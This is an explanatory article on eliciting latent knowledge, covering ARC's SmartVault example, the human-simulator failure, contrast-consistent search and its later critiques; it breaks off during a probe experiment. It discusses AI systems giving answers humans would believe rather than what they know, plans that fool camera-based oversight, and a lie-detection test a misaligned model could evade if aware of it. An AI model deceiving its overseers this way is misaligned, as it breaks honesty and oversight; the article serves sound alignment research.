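# From unsupervised knowledge discovery to weak-to-strong generalization

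## Learning what a model knows when nobody can check its answers

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a machine learning model to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check its answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave the problem its standard form. Knowledge is "latent" when a model uses it internally but does not reliably report it. In a talk with the same title, Christiano gave the simple example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. The model may work out the positions and velocities of the objects on screen because these help with the prediction, even though it outputs only the next frame.

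Two sets of experiments, both involving the researcher Collin Burns, took different approaches to this problem. In 2022, Burns and colleagues searched the internal computations of language models for signs of truth, without using labels that marked statements as true or false. In 2023, Burns and a team at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker, error-prone ones. It is debatable whether the later work continues the earlier, and whether either recovers what a model knows or only what a person would say. The problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), remains open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes ELK as a challenge to any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that relies on an AI's honesty.

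### Some machine-learning terms

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which produces a pretrained model. Finetuning continues training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, such as answering questions. At both stages, an algorithm called gradient descent makes small changes to the parameters to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones.

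In supervised training, each example comes with a label, which is the answer that someone or something has marked as correct. Unsupervised training uses no such labels. Pretraining is unsupervised because the next word comes from the text itself. Trusted labels are labels known to be correct. They are scarcer than you might expect because most labels come from people, who make mistakes.

While a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations. These must contain whatever the model has worked out about the input, but not in a form that people can read directly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. For example, it might take a model's activations for "Paris is in France" and output "true" or "false". Researchers usually train probes with labels, but contrast-consistent search, the 2022 method, looked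 for knowledge without them.

### Where human judgment stops helping

Most ways of finetuning a model to answer questions rely on people at some point. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A model trained to imitate human text may reproduce human errors, and a model trained to produce text that people rate highly may make errors that the raters cannot detect. The imitation problem appeared early. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) mention that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would repeat the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck.

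A fact-checker can catch a false claim about broken mirrors. Errors are harder to catch when the model has encoded knowledge that nobody available can check. Evans and colleagues compare the human judge in this case to a hunter-gatherer evaluating the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The judge's verdict will reflect what hunter-gatherers find believable. Hiring more judges of the same kind doesn't help, since they share the same blind spots. Asking the model doesn't help either, though EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this the most common approach to finding out what a model has encoded. If training rewarded answers that judges believed, we should expect the model to give believable answers, whether or not they are true.

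One would instead like an honest model, which is different from a truthful one. Evans and colleagues define a system as truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. A system that mistakes a plane for a bird and says "It's a bird" is being honest, though its statement is false. If it mistakes a bird for a plane but still says "It's a bird", its statement is true but dishonest. An honest system whose beliefs are all correct is also truthful.

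Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a public standard for AI because people can check a statement against the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worry that if training rewards both honesty and some convenient falsehood, the system may satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. This is a good argument when somebody can check the claims, but ELK concerns claims that nobody can check, for which the model's own beliefs are the best remaining target.

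*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an answer to a question about some quantity as honest if it gives the value that the system's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the system observes. The paper also proves that, in suitable environments, if a system is capable enough and has enough information to infer the answer, it is truthful exactly when it is honest, which is why an honest answer would be worth having.

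### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The building has far too many sensors and actuators for a person to operate, so the owner trains an AI to run them. The AI's core is a predictor, which takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that the camera would record next. The system searches through many action sequences, people judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video they like.

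The weakness is that people judge the video, which can look fine even when the diamond is gone. A complicated sequence of actions might swap in a fake or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. More cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with that remedy because it may fail against sophisticated enough plans and leaves the owner in an arms race with their own security system.

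The predictor's internal computation is a better source of information. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a thief has covered the lens, its computation must take the covered lens into account, since it could not otherwise have made the right forecast. The proposal is to attach a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which has access to this computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

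The reporter also needs training, but nobody can provide trusted labels for the cases that matter most. People can label easy cases, such as scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any attempt at tampering is obvious. Researchers hope that a reporter that learns to answer easy questions will also answer hard ones correctly.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano and colleagues explore how the hope could fail by imagining that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram that uses arrows to show which facts influence which, and assigns probabilities to them. The two nets may use different concepts. The predictor's might record what occupies each point in space, while the human's has a single entry for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack".

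One possible reporter, the direct translator, looks up what the predictor has inferred and converts it into human terms. For the diamond, it would find the relevant point in space and check which of the human's categories covers it. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, takes only the video and the action sequence from the predictor, works out what a person would conclude from seeing them, and gives that as its answer.

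Three cases show where the reporters agree and where they part. In each, the question is whether the diamond is still on the pedestal.

| What happens | What a person concludes from the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault repels a thief | Still there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Gone | No | No |
| A thief puts a picture before the lens, then takes the diamond | Still there | No | Yes |

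When the vault repels the thief, the predictor's internal state represents the diamond as present, and a person would also conclude that it is there, so both reporters answer yes. In the open theft, both answer no because the predictor's state represents the diamond as missing and a person can see that it is gone. In the hidden theft, the predictor's state represents the picture and the missing diamond, and the direct translator reports both. The human simulator does not use that part of the computation. It relies on a video identical to the one from the successful defence and a list of actions too complicated for a person to follow, so it still answers yes.

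The training set contains only the first two kinds of case, because people can label only those with confidence. On that set the two reporters give identical answers and get identical loss, so nothing in the data leads gradient descent to one rather than the other.

Now suppose the labels are imperfect, and the training set includes one hidden theft that fooled the labeler into answering "yes". The human simulator also answers "yes" and matches the label, while the direct translator correctly answers "no" and is penalized. Errors in the labels therefore push training towards the simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside, but in an appendix they propose counting an answer as wrong only if a person confidently judges it worse than an alternative, having an AI critic point out what the labeler may have missed, and finding ways to learn from less data. If 10,000 examples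 were enough to train an honest reporter, they estimate, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. Ordinary labeling has a far higher error rate, and OpenAI's 2023 experiments with weak supervisors deliberately used error-prone labels.

Friedl and colleagues proved formal versions of both halves of the argument. In their example, a model learns to judge computer code from the labels of an engineer, who is the evaluator, and is then given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to catch. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every "robustly capable" system (one that earns the best possible score under any change of circumstances) copies the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may still produce one that copies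 the evaluator.

The theorems show that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, but not that such feedback always fails to produce an honest model. Real models are not optimal under every change of circumstances, so one might fail to learn its supervisor's pattern of errors, and gradient descent favours some solutions over others that score the same. The theorems also leave room for methods that look inside the model or exploit the tendencies of training.

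Christiano and colleagues argue that training could favour the human simulator over the direct translator if the predictor's concepts are far enough from human ones. They grant that the direct translator looks plausible at first, since the predictor has already inferred what happened, and looking up its conclusion seems simpler than building a model of a person. But the complexity of a model of human reasoning is fixed, while the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from human ones. Translating points in space into "inside the vault" takes a few lines, but translating atoms or fields might take vastly more. Past some point the simulator is simpler, so a penalty on complexity would select it.

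Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways around this, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Its *ELK prize results* pairs most families of ideas with a counterexample. One family proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator has to give the same answers whenever the videos are identical. But a bad reporter could give varied yet uninformative answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the stories that a person would find compatible with the video.

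The original report had also considered checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some dishonest set of answers would always pass such checks, though they called the argument "very far from watertight". Their suspicion is relevant to the 2022 method, which relies on a consistency test.

### The simulator need not want to please anyone

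The human simulator is a reporter that does its own reasoning, at roughly human level, and ignores the better-informed predictor next to it. The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that picturing the simulator as a system that knows about the theft and says what the owner would like to hear mistakes where the difficulty lies.

The post illustrates this with a setup that has no predictor, in which developers train a model directly on questions and flawless human answers. The model would plausibly learn to work out the answers itself, since predicting what people think adds a step without making the reasoning any easier. But it would fail on a question that no human could answer, because nothing in its training taught it to do better, and this failure would not require any motive. The original setup includes a predictor because it learns from sensor data, which are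 not limited to what people can label. The aim is a reporter structured to draw on that extra knowledge.

The post concedes that human biases in the labels make a model more likely to learn to predict the labeler. Its author was also unsure whether others use the term in the same way. The distinction is still useful. Both kinds of reporter miss the hidden theft, but one that predicts the labeler will also copy the labeler's careless mistakes, while one that reasons independently at human level need not.

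### Worst case and average case

Christiano and colleagues look for a training method that works however the predictor represents the world. They do this on paper, through a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a predictor for which it would fail. One coherent failure is enough to reject the method, no matter how unlikely that predictor is. The failure must be blatant, meaning that the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows that it is wrong. They don't formally define "knows" because, they argue, the failures found so far are clear without a definition.

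They set such a severe standard because a method that works on today's systems might stop working soon after AI passes human ability, with little warning and little time to replace it. They add that one can test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment takes. At the time of the report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent.

In the experiments that followed, researchers have mostly studied an easier question, often called average-case ELK, which is how often a method recovers the right answer from existing models. Experiments can settle that, at least for the models and questions tested. But a good score doesn't show whether the method will work on a later model whose internal concepts are less like ours, which is the case the builder and breaker were arguing about.

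In the 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues also anticipated a difficulty with reading activations directly. If a single neuron represented whether the diamond was present, researchers could simply look at it. But a capable predictor might also contain a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond". The two neurons agree on questions that people can answer correctly, so accuracy on those questions can't distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues thought that the second neuron's connections to other neurons might identify it.

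## The 2022 method that looked for knowledge without any labels

Collin Burns, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley and Haotian Ye of Peking University published contrast-consistent search (CCS) in December 2022. They thanked Christiano for discussions and cited his 2021 report, but chose to work on the average-case version of the problem it described.

The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. If "cats are mammals" is true, "cats are not mammals" is false. Most other properties that a language model represents don't flip this way, because a sentence and its negation are usually in the same language, on the same topic and in much the same tone. So if researchers search the activations for something that flips whenever a statement is negated, they might find a representation of truth without labeling which statements are true.

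### From one question to two statements

The researchers start with a set of yes-no questions and write out both answers to each. "Are cats mammals?" gives one text that ends in "Yes" and another that ends in "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, written x⁺ and x⁻. The researchers feed each text to the model separately and record the activations, usually those in the last layer at the final token (a word or part of a word). The answers can be any two that exclude each other. For a film review that reads "I loved this movie", one text ends in "positive" and the other in "negative". Exactly one text in each pair must be true, but the researchers don't need to know which.

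The activations within a pair differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A search for something that flips within each pair could therefore find the last word instead of the truth. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, then do the same for the "No" texts.

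Suppose that one activation is 5 for true statements ending in "Yes" and 3 for false ones, but 1 for true statements ending in "No" and −1 for false ones. If half the statements in each group are true, the averages are 4 and 0. After subtraction the activation is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one, whatever the last word. (Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, which they found less important.)

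In real activations, subtracting an average removes the average effect of the last word, but perhaps not every trace of it. The example also assumes that each answer is right half the time. Burns and colleagues ensured this by balancing their datasets, which requires knowing the correct answers even though the probe is never given them.

### The probe and its loss

The probe is about as simple as a classifier can be. It multiplies each normalized activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

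p(x) = σ(θ · φ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the list of normalized activations for the text x, θ is the list of weights and b is the constant. One can think of θ as a direction in the space of activations, and p(x) depends on how far φ(x) lies along that direction. Training changes only θ and b, not the language model.

In place of labels, CCS has a loss with two terms, and training adjusts θ and b to lower it. The consistency term is

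(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))²

and is zero when the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. On its own it would allow a useless probe that gives 0.5 to everything. The confidence term is

min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

and is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. This term would also allow a useless probe on its own, one that gives zero to everything. A probe that does well on both has to give one member of each pair a high probability and the other a low one.

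| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The full loss is the average over all pairs. Burns and colleagues train the probe ten times from random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, which again needs no labels. To answer a new question, they average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), since both should be the probability that the answer is "Yes", and check whether the average is above 0.5.

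### Which end means "true"?

In the first two rows of the table, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the answer "Yes" and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 give "No", but the loss is 0.01 in both cases. Reversing the signs of θ and b flips the whole probe in this way, changing every probability p to 1 − p, and the loss stays the same for any pair whose probabilities add up to 1. CCS therefore sorts statements into two groups, but its loss doesn't indicate which group is true.

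Burns and colleagues scored the probe on the test set twice, taking each of its two groups as the true one in turn, and reported the higher accuracy. They mention this in a sentence and add that one could identify the true group without labels by joining statements together. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Spain" in opposite groups. One must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence, and the group that contains it is the false group. This should work if the model can handle conjunctions, but they describe it only as possible in principle and report no test of it. It would also only identify which group is true. What a human would say about Paris and Rome follows the same rule, so this method can't be used to distinguish a model's belief from a human simulator's answer.

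A reviewer later objected, in a comment under Burns's companion essay on the method, that this scoring rule weakens the claim to use no labels and gives CCS an unfair advantage. Since the better of two opposite scores can't be below 50 per cent, CCS can never score worse than chance, whereas the methods compared with it can. The size of the advantage depends on the probe. If a probe guesses at random on 400 balanced questions, the number in most of the test sets, picking the better score raises its expected accuracy from 50 per cent to about 52. But a probe that was wrong 60 per cent of the time would be recorded as 60 per cent accurate. The reviewer, who had not rerun the experiments, understood from others that a fairer comparison noticeably lowers the headline numbers, but thought the results generally held up.

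### Results on six models

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models dating from about 2019 to 2021, using ten datasets. The tasks included judging whether a review is positive, sorting news articles by topic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and picking the right ending for a story. From each dataset they took 1,000 examples (500 for the smallest), trained the probe on 60 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. They phrased each task in about nine ways, because small differences in wording can change a model's answers.

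Burns and colleagues mainly compared the method with zero-shot prompting, which gives the model a question without worked examples and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Models often produce one answer more often than the other whatever the question, so they shifted the threshold until each answer came up half the time. This calibration raised zero-shot accuracy by about 5 points. They also trained an ordinary probe on the correct labels as an upper limit.

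| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Across five models, CCS beat zero-shot prompting by 4 percentage points on average, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. The average leaves out a sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test questions.

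The gains varied widely between models. T5 gained almost 13 points, more than 60 per cent of the total improvement. The mean gain on the other four was under 2 points, and on RoBERTa CCS did worse than calibrated zero-shot prompting. GPT-J is the only one of the six models built like GPT-3, to read text from left to right and predict the next word. CCS reached 61.7 per cent accuracy on it, where guessing would give 50. Across the five models, CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between calibrated zero-shot prompting and the probe trained with labels.

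Still, it was far from obvious in 2022 that a search without labels would find anything related to truth. Further tests suggest that the probe hadn't just learned a quirk of one dataset. Burns and colleagues trained it on one dataset and tested it on the others, including ones with different answer words. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews scored an average of 71.8 per cent on the other datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset.

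Sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to find the direction, though results from so little data varied a lot. Burns and colleagues also tried a method with no consistency loss. They took the difference between the two sets of activations in each pair and found the direction along which these differences varied most. This scored 70.1 per cent, against 71.2 for CCS. They took this as a sign that truth is salient, meaning that it stands out in the model's representations. But the small gap in scores also suggests that most of CCS's performance comes from building contrast pairs, and that the consistency loss, the basis of the argument about truth and logic, adds little.

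### When the model's answers are unreliable

Showing that CCS can find knowledge that a model fails to report requires cases where the model answers wrongly but its activations still encode the right answer. An accuracy score on ordinary questions doesn't show this. Burns and colleagues tried to create such cases by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, for example that Americans live for 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. They expected models to imitate these answers and get the next question wrong, even if the models' activations still encoded the right answer.

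On UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the misleading text lowered zero-shot accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1 to 83.8. This is the result one would hope for from a method that reads a model's knowledge rather than its answers, but it comes from a single model. The misleading text mostly had little effect on the other models. GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy even rose by 3 points, and on DeBERTa the text lowered CCS accuracy by about 3 points and zero-shot accuracy by less than 1.

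How the misleading text affected UnifiedQA is also unclear. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the model may have been reacting to an unusual prompt rather than copying falsehoods. On film reviews, however, the added text made irrelevant words and numbers more probable as answers, which they interpret as some evidence of imitation. CCS was robust to the misleading text only when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 73.5 per cent, about as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers did.

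Another experiment gives clearer evidence that CCS does more than recover a model's output. The original version of DeBERTa is trained to fill in blanks, so its output should be mostly uninformative when the text has none. Burns and colleagues gave it Amazon reviews without blanks, and moved the word "positive" or "negative" away from the end of the text, where the probe reads. CCS was 93.7 per cent accurate, compared with 71.6 per cent for the best answer they could extract from the output. So the activations held information about the reviews that was missing from the output. But any reader can tell whether a review is positive, so this information also matches what a human would say.

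The same is true of all ten datasets, since people had supplied the answers or could check them. Burns and colleagues also note that even a perfect search works only if the model can judge whether a statement is true and actually does so while reading it.

### Why go without labels?

The method was only slightly better than asking the model, but Burns (2022) gives an argument for it that doesn't depend much on the size of the gain. The argument appears in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, the essay that accompanied the paper. It concerns "GPT-n", an imagined successor to GPT-3 that still learns by predicting text but knows far more than people do. For example, a model trained to predict news articles from their dates might become good at predicting next year's news. It isn't obvious how an experiment on today's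 models could tell us anything about GPT-n.

Burns thinks the most important difference between GPT-3 and GPT-n is that people can check GPT-3's answers but won't be able to check GPT-n's. This limits any method that learns from human labels, but CCS doesn't use human judgments as input. The researchers build a contrast pair for "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" the same way as for an unsolved problem in mathematics, and they compute the same loss. Burns argues that if a method like this works on questions people can check, that may be meaningful evidence that it will work on questions they can't.

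CCS avoids the model's outputs as well as labels because doing without hand-written labels isn't enough for this argument. GPT-3's pretraining was also unsupervised, but its answers are predictions of what people would write.

Burns points out a gap in this argument. The method may not depend on human ability, but the model's features might. He guesses that the only truth-like feature in language models of the time meant roughly "what a human would say is true", while a superhuman model might also have one for what the model itself thinks. If he is right, CCS succeeded in 2022 by finding the feature that one would want it to avoid in GPT-n. The experiments would then show that CCS can find a truth-like feature without labels, but they would provide little evidence about which one it finds when a model has both.

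Burns is careful about this, and more so than the paper. He lists several things that he thinks the paper does not show:

- that future models will represent truth in a simple way when people don't know the answer (he predicts that they will, but the results have no bearing on it);
- that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense;
- that one can tell what a model believes from what a human would say, in current models or future ones;
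- that CCS can recover superhuman knowledge;
- that it can detect lies by a model that is actively deceptive, such as one trained to play the negotiation game Diplomacy;
- that the method is ready for use, since it sometimes does no better than chance and seems less consistent on models of GPT-J's type, for reasons he didn't understand.

He does claim that one can use a model's activations to classify statements as true or false with surprisingly high accuracy and no human supervision, sometimes even when the model's outputs are unreliable.

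### Three worries about GPT-n

Burns gives three reasons why he doesn't expect CCS in its 2022 form to find what GPT-n believes. One is that the method isn't reliable enough, which worries him least because he regards it as a prototype with plenty of room for improvement.

He takes more seriously the possibility that GPT-n has superhuman knowledge but never connects it to sentences. MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, has superhuman concepts of the games it plays, but none of them are tied to language. GPT-n might likewise be able to predict events without representing whether the sentences it reads are true, in which case a probe would have no such representation to find.

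His answer begins with a thought experiment in which GPT-n is given a list of very hard questions, each followed by the correct answer, and then a new question of the same sort. A good enough predictor should continue the pattern by answering correctly, if it knows the answer in any reasonable sense. To do this it has to infer that the writer of the list tells the truth, and so, Burns argues, it has to represent whether the statements are true. If GPT-n doesn't do this by default, developers could perhaps get it to by writing a prompt that makes a truthful superhuman author seem likely, or by changing the training slightly.

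The first step is persuasive, but the second is weaker. A model could work out the right answer when it predicts the next word without representing truth in a way that a linear probe can read. Burns expects a simple representation because other abstract features, such as the sentiment of a text, often correspond to directions in activation space. This is a reasonable bet for statements that people understand, but we don't know how well it carries over to knowledge that no person has.

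The remaining worry is the human simulator. GPT-n would still learn from human text, so it would presumably still represent what a human would say, and CCS might find that representation. Burns thinks this is likely by default.

### Four hypotheses for finding the right feature

Burns proposes to deal with this by finding all the truth-like features and then working out which one is the model's belief. The plan works only if four hypotheses hold.

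The number of truth-like features has to be small, and Burns expects it to be, because a model should represent only what helps it predict text. Tracking whether a statement is true, or whether a human would think so, may often help, but tracking whether Bill Gates would think so would rarely help unless the prompt mentions him. Burns imagines that one to three bits of information would be enough to pick out the right feature. Each bit halves the candidates, so this means between two and eight features. Even ten bits, or 1,024 features, would not worry him much. But representing many points of view could help a model predict text from millions of authors, and later critics of CCS doubted that the number would be small.

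Researchers also have to be able to list these features. Burns suggests running CCS, then running it again to find another low-loss probe that is decorrelated with the first, and so on. He doesn't discuss the problem that the two features that matter most are strongly correlated on ordinary questions, because the model and a well-informed human agree on most of them. If researchers ran the second search on these questions and required the probes to be uncorrelated, they would exclude the feature they were looking for. They would need questions on which people and the model often disagree, and would have to find them without knowing the answers.

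The third hypothesis, that the model's belief is on the list, depends on the argument about hard questions above. The last is that researchers can settle the few remaining bits without labels, and Burns describes a test for this.

### The 50/50 test

CCS might find exactly two features, one for what GPT-n believes and one for what a human would say, without showing which is which. Burns, who credits the idea to the researcher Beth Barnes, suggests that researchers could test both on questions that only a superhuman model can answer. The human feature should be near 50/50 between true and false, because a human wouldn't know the answers, while the belief feature should be confident. Researchers could then keep the confident one.

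The following made-up probabilities of a "Yes" answer show where this works and where it doesn't.

| Question | What the model believes | What a human would say |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Does this 400-digit number have an even number of prime factors? | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Is the diamond still there? (after a theft hidden from the camera) | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The two features agree on the question about cats, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The question about prime factors separates them as Burns describes. The CCS loss alone would be enough to separate them, because a probe that gives 0.5 to both statements has a loss of 0.25 on that pair, while one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

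The test fails in the diamond example because the theft is hidden and the owner is sure that the diamond is there. The human feature is therefore as confident as the belief feature, and each has a loss of 0.0025. Researchers would see two confident probes that disagree, so they would know that something is wrong but not which probe to trust. ELK is about this case, where people are mistaken rather than ignorant.

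The test is defensible if there are only two features, because researchers choose the questions. They need only one bit to tell the features apart, so they could pick questions on which people clearly have no opinion, such as the one about prime factors, identify the belief feature there, and then use it on the diamond. But a third feature might follow the model's knowledge where people have no opinion and follow people's opinions where they are sure. Its answers would be roughly those of a very learned person who shared our blind spots. It would give a confident answer about the prime factors and pass the test, then indicate that the diamond is safe. To rule it out, researchers would need questions on which people are confidently wrong and some way of knowing that they are wrong, which amounts to a trusted label.

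The test also depends on the probe's probabilities being well calibrated. CCS training rewards confidence, so a probe may give a confident answer even when the human feature leans only slightly one way. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities among the improvements still to be made.

Burns considers another feature that would pass the test, one that represents what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI would know as much as GPT-n, so it would be just as confident on hard questions. He suggests looking at the questions where this feature and the belief feature disagree, since those are where the misaligned AI lies. If lying takes some awareness of the lie, the activations behind the misaligned answers should predict these disagreements better than the activations behind the honest ones, and researchers could measure that. He offers this only as a rough sketch. It assumes that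 the misaligned AI doesn't know about the test, and the essay as a whole assumes that GPT-n isn't trying to hide what its activations represent.

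## Tests that showed the unlabeled method finding other features

Burns expected language models to have only a handful of truth-like features, few enough to list and sort through. Within a few months, other researchers began checking what CCS had found. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger reran CCS on two of the original models, UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a probe trained with labels was at least 90 per cent accurate.

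Some of his results supported the method. A single CCS probe trained on all the datasets did about as well as separate probes for each, so it had found something that the tasks share. But high accuracy was easier to get than the original paper suggested. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75 per cent on some of the easier datasets, partly because the scoring rule takes the better of two opposite answers. In a comment under the post, one of the CCS authors agreed that random probes were the right baseline, but pointed out that going from 75 to 95 per cent still removes four fifths of the errors.

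### Twenty directions, or one?

Roger also ran CCS repeatedly on the same activations, requiring each new probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. If only one direction carried information about truth, the second search should have failed. On UnifiedQA, accuracy fell from 92 per cent on the first search to 91 on the second, and was only slightly lower after 20 searches. Roger concluded that there were at least 20 candidates for the model's beliefs. Mixtures of these directions often work too, so he estimated that picking the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, whereas Burns had imagined one to three.

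The CCS author replied that 20 directions need not classify statements in 20 different ways. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with a thousand dimensions, many different planes will separate them and sort the statements identically. Roger hadn't measured whether the probes classified any statements differently. His result rules out a unique direction, but there could still be only a few distinct truth-like features. Settling this requires questions on which two such features would lead to different answers.

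### What the consistency loss adds

Roger also found that on questions outside the training set, CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2, the loss of a probe that ignores the text and always outputs 0.4. These probes often rated "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false. They were still accurate because they usually gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The CCS author didn't think this mattered much, since a method that needs no labels can train on any new question. But if a probe can break the consistency rule and remain accurate, consistency is probably not the main reason for its accuracy.

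In May 2023, Scott Emmons used the original paper's numbers to argue that most of CCS's performance came from the contrast pairs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, credit him with pointing out that the original paper's simpler method is about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. That method has no consistency loss and finds the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most.

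This doesn't mean that consistency plays no part. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two texts along some direction. Normalization makes the average of each zero, so the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use this formula to explain why both methods favour whatever feature differs most between the two texts. The simpler method thus rewards much the same thing as CCS without an explicit rule about probabilities.

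Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agree on more answers than their accuracies alone would predict. They took this as a hint that future methods with other motivations would behave similarly. The formula weakens that inference, because the two methods have more in common than their motivations suggest.

### Any rule can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research, also proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out knowledge. Take any rule that sorts questions into two groups, however silly, and build a probe that answers "Yes" with certainty for one group and "No" with certainty for the other. Its loss is zero. Suppose the rule is to answer "Yes" whenever a question begins with the letter A:

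- "Are cats reptiles?" gives p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0, so the loss is (1 − (1 − 0))² + min(1, 0)² = 0.
- "Is Paris in France?" gives p(x⁺) = 0 and p(x⁻) = 1, so the loss is (0 − (1 − 1))² + min(0, 1)² = 0.

Both answers are wrong and the loss is perfect. A second theorem extends this to probes that are less than certain. Starting from any probe, one can flip its answers on any questions one likes without changing the loss. (The proof uses a corrected loss that treats probabilities near 1 as confident too, since the original checks only for probabilities near 0.)

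A probe trained with labels can also give wrong answers on new questions, but it has to fit the labels on its training questions. The CCS loss only constrains how the probabilities for the two halves of a pair relate to each other, so it doesn't constrain the answers even on the training questions.

The theorems do not show that CCS will learn a silly rule. A linear probe can follow the first-letter rule only if the model's activations encode it in a suitable form and training finds it. In an interview with podcast host Daniel Filan (2024), co-author Vikrant Varma said that the outcome therefore depends on what is simple to extract from a real model. Filan suggested in defence of CCS that most of what a sentence conveys is its meaning, so whether it is true might well be what stands out. Varma agreed that this could hold for simple statements.

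### Bananas and sheds

Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind tested which features stand out in practice. They used T5, which Burns and colleagues had also tested; a version of T5 finetuned to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, which processes text from left to right. They trained each CCS probe from 50 random starting points and reported all the results, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

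The unlabeled methods did well at classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative from Chinchilla's activations. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at classifying sentiment fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, while many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews by the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

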